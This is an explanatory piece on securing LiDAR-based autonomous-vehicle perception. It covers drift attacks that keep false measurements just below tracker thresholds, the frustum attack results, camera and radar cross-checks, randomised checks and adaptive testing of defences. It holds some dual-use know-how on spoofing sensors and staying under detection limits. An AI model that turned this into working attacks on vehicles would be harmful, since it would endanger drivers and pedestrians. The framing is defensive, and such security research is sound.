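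Digital signatures protect stored settings, but some vehicles also adjust their calibration while driving. If the checking stage adjusts its calibration using the same data it is checking, false data could gradually change what it accepts. To limit this, the stage can compare each adjustment with the last workshop calibration and reject large changes. A long series of slightly false measurements could also raise a threshold that adapts to recent errors, but a fixed upper limit prevents it from rising indefinitely.

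The parser needs similar limits. A Velodyne HDL-32E sends about 175 packets per scan, according to *What Would Trojans Do?*, and each has a known structure. The parser can reject a packet with the wrong length before reading its contents, and stop accepting packets once a scan is full. Developers can also test the parser with many malformed packets. These measures reduce the risk that a packet will crash the stage or run an attacker's code.

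### Drifting below the threshold

Tracking software can miss an object that an attacker moves a little at a time, because the software uses each accepted measurement to predict the next one.

Suppose each false measurement puts a car 0.2 m farther away than predicted, while the expected error is 0.3 m. No single residual looks unusual. If the tracker fully adopts the new speed each time, the total error after five measurements is

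0.2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 3 m

Hallyburton and colleagues tested a frustum attack of this kind on a tracker with a limit that should accept 99% of correct measurements. In a motorway scene where the vehicle was following a car at a constant distance, five false measurements over one second made the car appear to accelerate away. The researchers argue that adaptive cruise control would then speed the vehicle up and close the gap, but they tested only the tracker in this scene.

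In another scene, at a junction, the attack made a car 35 m away appear to accelerate towards the vehicle. The tracker accepted eight of ten false positions over two seconds and predicted a collision about one second later. Each attack used no more than 65 points per scan.

Comparing the object with an independent source can stop the error from growing. A car 1.5 m high is 50 pixels tall in the camera image at 30 m if the focal length is 1,000 pixels. If the LiDAR data shows that it has moved to 40 m, it should have shrunk to 37.5 pixels. This check doesn't require the car's real height, because it compares the change in size with the change in distance. But at 33 m the car should still be about 45 pixels tall, so errors in its outline could hide a 3 m drift.

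Adding up small disagreements over time can reveal drift sooner, but it also requires a tolerance. LD3, which compares the vehicle's estimated lane position with the camera's, ignores disagreements of up to 0.6 m. An attacker could keep the error just below that limit indefinitely. The error can't keep growing without causing an alarm, though, because the camera provides an independent reference.

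### Randomised sensing and extra sensors

Random pulse timing helps against the frustum attack by making injection harder, but it doesn't stop mirrors, some removal attacks, altered objects or compromised firmware.

The stage could also choose at random which checks to run. Suppose it has time for only one of two slow checks per scan, and only one of them can detect a particular attack. The chance of choosing that check at least once in five scans is

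1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

Choosing at random between two checks makes it harder for an attacker to prepare, but running both every time would be better if the computer is fast enough. Randomising the threshold helps less, because an attacker can stay below its lowest possible value.

Radar provides another check against a frustum attack because it measures distance and speed independently. An attacker would have to imitate the object in the radar data too, or exploit the radar's low resolution. However, Khan and colleagues cite research on objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. Sensors from one supplier may also share a firmware weakness, so adding more of them may not protect against a compromised update.

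### Testing with informed attackers

An adaptive test is useful only if it gives the attacker enough freedom. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* tested CARLO against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker used an optimisation program to try to create a false car while shrinking the detector's box around it, since a smaller box might look less empty. The attack failed, apparently because the program could only move the false points as a group, which barely changed the box. The frustum attack, which needed no knowledge of the perception software, later passed CARLO at least 92% of the time.

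Testers therefore need to try different kinds of attack, including ones that cause alarms about real objects. They should inject as many points as current equipment can, rather than stopping at the old limit of 200. They also need to keep the false alarm rate fixed when comparing defences, and test whether the vehicle brakes or steers differently.

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found that few attacked sensor fusion and that real-world testing was limited. Publishing the defences' source code would make it easier to design tests based on how the defences work. It would also help settle whether Shadow-Catcher's poor results against the frustum attack came from the method or from the testers' reimplementation of it.
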